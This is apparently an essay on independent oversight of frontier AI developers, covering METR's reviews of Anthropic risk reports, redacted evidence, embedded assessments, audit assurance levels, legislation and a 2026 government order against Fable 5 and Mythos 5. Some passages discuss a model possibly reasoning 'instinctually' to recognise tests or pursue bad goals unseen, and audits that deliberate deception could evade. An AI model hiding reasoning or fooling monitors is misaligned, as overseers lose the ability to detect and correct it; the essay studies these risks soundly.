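An organisation that withholds information cannot dismiss its critics for lacking it. After Chernobyl, Cumbrian farmers asked the agriculture ministry for earlier measurements of caesium on the hilltops, so they could check its claim that there had been no significant contamination before the accident. The ministry referred them to documents that contained none, and the farmers concluded that officials were either hiding the measurements or had never made them. One farmer expected that anyone who blamed Sellafield for a child's leukaemia would be asked "what evidence have you?", even though the authorities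 had chosen not to do the monitoring that might have provided it. Wynne thinks such complaints probably reflected unrealistic hopes of what science could establish in an emergency, but the farmers were right that their lack of data did not support the ministry's claim.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that refuses to publish its test results, or never ran a test that only it could have run, and then dismisses critics for having no proof that its safeguards are weak. The company still has to support its own claim.

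But the reply does not show that the safeguards are weak. How much a reader should infer from silence depends on why companies stay silent. Suppose 20 of every 100 safeguards fail a test, and companies publish 70% of the passes but only 20% of the failures. This leaves 24 passes and 16 failures unpublished, so an unpublished result has a 40% chance of being a failure, twice the overall rate. If companies had to keep every result secret for security reasons, the chance would remain 20%.

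When a company must keep details secret for safety, a responsible critic will avoid a confident verdict on that part of the evidence but can still give a conditional one. For example, a critic might argue that the company should not release the model if its filter misses more than one in a thousand requests for help with a weapon. An independent body with access to the filter's miss rate could then check whether it meets that condition.

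## What outside evaluators find when they are let in

Since 2025 METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public material. In reviews published in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It was less convinced by the company's arguments for that conclusion and its assessment of how close its models were to a threshold.

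### From agreement to a disputed threshold

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR read the drafts with and without the passages Anthropic meant to withhold from the public, and asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. In its October review, METR agreed that the risk was low, found the evidence reasonably complete, and judged that withholding the passages was justified on balance.

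METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test or pursuing a bad goal may take only simple reasoning, and that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of this "instinctually" without the tests revealing it. METR thought this unlikely given the model's limited abilities, so its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion fell only slightly.

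The next March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again received a fuller version than the public did, with five extra passages.

The May 2026 review was much harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and it had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

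Anyone could have made that last objection from the published text, but finding the miscounted answer probably required access to the survey responses. METR had non-public material from Anthropic for this review, including some that Anthropic had shared for an earlier one.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed, so its access had exposed a weak argument for the conclusion.

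METR published two versions of this review because it expected Anthropic to revise the section. It directed readers to the first version, which judged the report as METR had received it. If METR had published only the second, readers might not have learned how weak the original argument was.

Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject in the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

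### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The dispute was about how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. The company meets it if two things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
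2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), repeated the point.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

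The public sentence was not false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading about the uncertainty. An indicator of 1.97 is 1.5% short of the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research anywhere near that precisely. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic knew it was below the threshold, when the company considered it plausible that it was above.

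Anthropic's position changed quickly after that. In a securities filing in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

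### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November review came out of a larger project, which METR described the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

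Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. For example, if it went from rising 10 points a year to rising 19, it would be rising 1.9 times as fast.

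| Estimate | Factor by which progress sped up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, so the real uncertainty is larger. METR offers two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Either the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

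METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline may have been a slow period for the company. A faster baseline would make the acceleration factor smaller. METR's estimate is also for October, so it cannot be used to determine whether the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold.

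Access clearly changed the estimate of the pace, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. He adds that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

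In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and most of the resulting experiments may fail.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out some of METR's caution when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure is for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and it is uncertain how far such gains carry over to messier work.

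### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment before publication. METR could still tell readers whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down.

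Readers cannot check the assessment's analysis of bottlenecks because that material is missing. Bottlenecks matter because if AI speeds up programming but every experiment still has to wait for scarce computer chips, the acceleration may soon level off. Mowshowitz understands METR to have found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which is one of the most worrying conclusions anyone could draw from the assessment.

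Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

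Some of this secrecy serves the public interest as well as a commercial one. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast should not want Anthropic to teach its competitors how to go faster. But the best evidence of how fast a company is moving is often a description of its methods, so a rule against helping competitors will remove much of the most worrying evidence, even if the company applies the rule honestly.

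Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR. Suppose a reader is 50% sure of a conclusion, and the full evidence would make them 95% sure. If they think there is an 80% chance that METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and would stay at 50% if it had not, they should be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% sure. If their trust in METR falls to 50%, the result drops to 72.5%. If the evidence were published, trust in METR would matter much less, because others could look for mistakes in METR's interpretation.

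METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous about the main estimate. Even if METR reported honestly, a second competent team might have reached a different figure from the same data. Readers would learn more if another evaluator examined the redacted material separately, even if neither could publish it.

### Embedded assessments

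Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose a more regular form of access. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have much the same access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee, and usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR had run short pilots at Anthropic and, with the non-profit Redwood Research, at OpenAI earlier in 2026. Each pilot involved a few people and had a narrow scope.

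Most outside evaluators test a model through a remote connection before its release, so they learn little about what the company does with the model internally or whether its internal safeguards work. An evaluator working on site can question the staff who run a system and investigate unexpected findings without negotiating a new agreement. Charnock and colleagues also think sensitive material is easier to protect if it never leaves the premises.

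They identify seven design questions. One is about terms such as security rules and legal protection for the evaluators, which they want both sides to agree on in advance. The table covers the other six.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | How the company monitors its own AI agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models behave as intended | All three at a minimum, with other areas later |
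| What can they see? | Systems, staff and documents | As much as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company likes, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
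| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body if all else fails |

METR's November review is a good argument for continuous assessment. The review was careful, but it covered Anthropic's models as of July and appeared sixteen weeks later, when it was already out of date as a guide to the company's newer models. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in thirty-two.

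Charnock and colleagues want the company to have only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. METR's terms included this last protection, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Narrower wording might not have changed much, though, because details that would help competitors are sensitive on almost any definition, and a finding can be both unfavourable and a genuine trade secret.

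An evaluator who finds a serious fault in a secret system could escalate it to the board without publishing the details, which partly makes up for what the public cannot see. Charnock and colleagues also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. But a board can ignore a warning, and outsiders might not know it had received one, so the proposal adds a government body as a last resort.

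Companies have some reasonable objections to letting evaluators in. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits, and they take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations and imposing a waiting period before they can take certain jobs. Some of these measures also make it easier for a company to control what evaluators see.

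Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman has since promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support, which commits them to little. Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, although it could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. If they work separately, this would reduce reliance on a single team's judgment.

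### What access costs

METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for money. Its *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR acknowledged in its assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period of work, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

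The company can also change what an evaluator examines. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But Anthropic lists this split among the three things the public most needs to know about AI development. It wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures, though for now readers have only the company's own account.

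Some terms of review are much worse than others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. That is reassuring about this review but is little evidence that the arrangement is sound, because a veto would have left the public with nothing to read and perhaps no sign that a review had taken place. METR expected different terms in future.

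Redactions matter less when the evaluator can say that they didn't affect its conclusions. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material missing from the public report, including long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. In November 2026, METR had to say that much of its best evidence had been left out and that this evidence had affected its conclusions.

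Access does not seem to have made METR timid. In November it criticised Anthropic's wording and told readers how much they were missing. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its estimate did not simply repeat what it already believed. We learn less from METR's repeated agreement that the risk was low, because an honest evaluator would agree if it was, and a timid one might agree regardless.

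A problem that is harder to fix is that METR worked mainly from interviews and from records that Anthropic supplied. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It could look for contradictions between sources, but it could not rule out that something important was missing from all of them. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

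Even so, access has been worth the limits on what evaluators can publish. Without it, the public would not know that Anthropic had privately thought it might have passed a factor of 2, or how its unreleased models affected the trend. Critics working only from published documents could not have found this out, however independent they were. They are still useful because they can press for the release of material that an evaluator has agreed not to publish. Mowshowitz, who needs no permission from Anthropic, praised the company for allowing the investigation, then backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress use a subpoena to get the full report.

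## The case for giving outsiders a part in release decisions

METR could tell the public that Anthropic had been too confident about a threshold, but it had no say in what Anthropic did with its models. The argument for giving outsiders a say runs as follows:

1. Releasing a frontier model puts people at risk who never agreed to it.
2. The company takes most of the gain and bears little of the harm.
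3. The people at risk cannot check the company's account of the danger.
4. Outsiders can add knowledge the company lacks, or represent the people at risk.
5. Therefore outsiders should have a part in the decision.

The conclusion also depends on the moral assumption that someone who gains by endangering others should not be the only judge of whether to do it. People who distrust regulation may reject this. They would let the company decide and make it pay for any damage, which works only if the company would pay.

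### Who bears the risk

A release may add very little danger if similar models are already available. In June 2026, the week the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Chinese developers were releasing strong models that anyone could download. Krikorian claims that the dangerous abilities were no longer confined to one American company, but doesn't claim that the Chinese models equalled Anthropic's.

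This objection limits the first premise but doesn't refute it. How much a new model adds to the danger is a factual question, and the company has an interest in a low estimate. The danger can also keep growing with no one responsible for it if ten companies each excuse a release by pointing to the other nine.

Withholding a useful model can also endanger people who never agreed to it, so the first premise applies to decisions in both directions.

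The second premise is too strong. Users may gain more from a model than the company does, and a disaster would hurt the company through lawsuits and lost customers. But the company would not bear all of the damage. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $3 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. The expected damage is $30 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, or $2 billion if victims can prove its responsibility only one time in five. In that case, a release that earns $5 billion would be profitable for the company but bad for society, unless everyone else gains more than $25 billion.

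Insurance could narrow this gap, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. For the argument to hold, it is enough that the company bears a smaller share of the harm than of the gain.

### What outsiders can add

Patients cannot check the evidence for their medicines either, yet few demand a vote on which drugs are sold. They can rely on a regulator that has seen the evidence. With frontier models, outsiders still mostly need the company's permission to see it. The third premise therefore supports giving the evidence to a competent outsider, but not necessarily to everyone, since some of it would help attackers.

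A company could reply to the fourth premise that outsiders know less than its own staff and that nobody elected them. But different bodies can meet these two objections, since evaluators can provide knowledge and elected politicians can represent the public.

An outside auditor who works with several companies can also compare their safeguards and pass on what works, which no company could learn alone. Brundage and colleagues add that people in a close team may stop voicing doubts, and that safety staff can face pressure to approve a model in time for its launch. They cite tests in which British and American government institutes found problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

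### Four degrees of power

Weaker versions of all four premises still hold, but "a part in the decision" could mean anything from a chance to comment to a veto.

| Power | What outsiders could do | What supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Respond to a draft of the company's safety case | The people at risk have interests that deserve a hearing | The company can ignore them |
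| Advice before release | Test the model or describe its likely effects, then make recommendations | Outsiders know things the company does not | The public may never learn what they advised |
| Verification | Examine private evidence and report whether the company's claims are true | The people at risk cannot check for themselves | An accurate account of a dangerous model does not stop its release |
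| Blocking | Forbid or delay a release | The company's interests differ from those of the people at risk | A mistaken or biased decision can do great harm |

Inviting public comment takes little effort, but companies usually publish a system card with the model, when the release decision is already final. They could publish a draft two weeks earlier, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Competitors would learn about the model sooner, which is a real but small disadvantage.

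Companies already take advice from evaluators such as METR. That advice would have more influence if companies had to explain publicly why they rejected a recommendation. They could also take advice from people with practical knowledge, such as hospital technicians.

The argument most directly supports verification, because verification addresses the third premise and leaves the release decision with the company. It also makes a false safety claim riskier, since the claim is more likely to be exposed.

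Giving outsiders the power to block a release needs further justification, because even though the company may be a biased judge, another judge could be worse. Supporters have to show that the outside body's mistakes would do less harm than the company's, counting both dangerous models released and useful ones blocked.

### Frontier AI auditing

The most detailed proposal for verification came from Brundage and colleagues in January 2026. They propose frontier AI audits, in which independent experts with access to private information would check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

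The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. If they tested only the main product, they could miss a riskier version running elsewhere. For example, a test of Anthropic's public chatbot would probably have found its bioweapon filters working, but they were off for contractors. Someone might also change a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company with a well-protected product may guard its model weights badly.

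Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with remote access to several versions of a model and some private information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
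| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to systems, internal records and staff | Carelessness, and test results chosen to look good | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
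| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks of tests, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also confirm that the company's own test results were repeatable and that it followed its procedure for approving the release. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, they thought the two higher levels might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

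METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 doesn't match any one level of this scheme. The interviews and internal data resembled AAL-2, but METR could not try the unreleased models, and even AAL-1 includes access to the system under review.

The proposal would also protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods between jobs in auditing and jobs in the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Under government-approved standards, a non-profit body would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation.

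The price of an outside audit is unlikely to deter the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost a company with annual revenue of $500 million 0.2% of that revenue. A lack of knowledge is harder to overcome. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports licensing private verifiers but concedes that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company did what it said it did without knowing whether that was enough.

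Audits could also favor companies that promise very little, since such promises are easy to keep. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong reasons for companies to comply with them. If only the careful companies volunteer, they take on the burden of being audited while the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

### What the law provides

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none. The AI Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict a model's sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover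 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies still don't need the Commission's approval before they launch a model.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can examine how a company makes its decisions, but it will come too late to affect many of them. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months.

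Members of the US Congress disagree about how much power to give outsiders. A 2025 Senate bill would go furthest, barring anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless they comply with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that House members circulated in June 2026, relies on private audits and gives no federal agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It would also ban states from regulating the development of models for three years, which could override laws like the one in Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought the three-year ban would make it do more harm than good. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Jay Obernolte drafted in July, keeps the audits and would override fewer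 state laws. The online commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that it also includes an emergency power.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources thought only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. That bill was separate from these, and senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing it.

A voluntary White House scheme under an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The scheme's details were still secret in September, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that a non-profit had gone to court to obtain them.

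### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after that executive order, the US government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model for the first time. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards of the newly released Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every company's leading models, not just Anthropic's.

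The next day the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. It required the company to get the government's approval before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

| Question | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
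|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak do? | It gave users the power of a cyber weapon | It revealed a few minor flaws that other models could also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, it would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model | No, it got almost no details and 90 minutes to comply |
| What was the order based on? | The government's own assessment of the risk | Apparently Amazon's report, which officials described only verbally |

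The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to the president. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares his posts with Anthropic's version. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also quotes an unnamed official accusing the company of "recklessness". Officials told Fox Business that five other companies had also got past the safeguards, and that doing so unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic first gave its version in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

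The public evidence on the first question favours Anthropic. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic ran this test itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government might have had stronger evidence, but it did not publish any.

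Public evidence does not show whether Anthropic refused to act. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had lost trust in Anthropic when it gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

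### No threshold and no review

The government had not published a threshold for withdrawing a model and gave no technical finding that Fable 5 had crossed one. Krikorian adds that the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while Anthropic carried out the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog recounts that even the letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later.

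Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that several departments normally review export licence applications, but that such a letter did not need their approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. When a member asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, but the report mentions no written assessment.

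The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had sent similar letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for information that a published procedure would have provided: what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested other companies' models in the same way, what would lead it to lift the order, and who would decide.

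The dispute ended through negotiation. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but an official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

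Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests the company had a commercial reason to cooperate. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors would worry if the government could switch off its products at any time.

The order led to a stronger safeguard against one technique. But this doesn't show that blocking made the public safer, because nobody has shown publicly that the technique was dangerous. The order also didn't leave a rule for other companies to follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold when Fable 5 returned, and Axios' sources said much work remained on a process for approving future models.

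### Four objections to a power to block

Delay is the most obvious cost. Suppose a review takes *t* weeks, and each week without the model costs the public *c*. If *r* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *s* the chance that the review finds it, and *H* the harm this would prevent, the review is worthwhile when

*rsH* > *tc*

If there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw, a 50% chance that the review finds it, and the flaw would cause $10 billion in harm (*H*), the review is worth $100 million. If each week of delay costs $20 million, the review should take less than five weeks. *H* includes only the harm that this model would add. If attackers could do most of the damage with another model, and *H* is only $2 billion, even a one-week review barely breaks even.

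Deadlines limit delay, but a rule must also settle what happens when the agency misses one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI that would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Models could then be released before an understaffed agency had finished testing them. If the developer had to wait instead, the agency could block a release by doing nothing. A fair rule might allow the agency one short extension if it gave written reasons.

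Mistakenly blocking a model is dangerous as well as expensive, because defenders lose the use of it. The same week that Anthropic shut down its models, more than 80 security leaders called the government's action reckless. They argued that it took tools from people repairing software while attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere. Krikorian thinks defenders generally gain more than attackers from open access because there are more defenders and they cooperate better. This may not hold for a model far ahead of its competitors, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender may take months to repair it. To limit the harm to defenders, regulators could let them use a model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, instead of banning it completely.

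The risk of political misuse is a stronger objection, and the June order makes it hard to dismiss. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, celebrated the new restrictions. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. This does not prove that the motive was revenge, but even an honest government cannot show that it acted fairly if its order is secret and it has published no standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the shortage of known facts itself a problem for the rule of law.

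Supporters of a blocking power can reply that the order shows the need for a proper law. The government already had a way to stop a model, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know it has such tools. Without a law, officials would keep a power that has few limits. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if outside tests found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. A law could require a published threshold that applies to every company, a written technical finding, a quick appeal to a court, and an expiry date for each order. These rules would make abuse easier to expose, though they would not prevent all of it, since a hostile government can also appoint the officials who write the findings.

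Industry could also capture the process. The largest companies have the most experts and the most contact with officials, so they may write rules that suit them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary on the dispute, warns that only a few models might then get through. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly to give governments a standard for when to act. The companies know the subject well, but they would benefit from a scale that rated jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

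Exempting small companies would reduce the risk that rules protect the biggest ones from competition. Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing, for example, covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). An exemption would not stop the rules from being too lenient on the companies they still cover. To prevent that, the people who set the safety standards need to be independent of the companies that have to meet them.

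These objections do not rule out letting outsiders block a release, but they limit that power to cases where a model would add serious dangers to those already present. The case for compulsory verification is stronger, because an auditor's mistake can mislead people but does not by itself keep a useful model from them.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

By July 2026 the heads of three leading companies had published plans for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test models before release (The Next Web, *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*) but disagreed about who should be in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. Demis Hassabis of Google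 DeepMind wanted the industry to fund a standards body under federal supervision.

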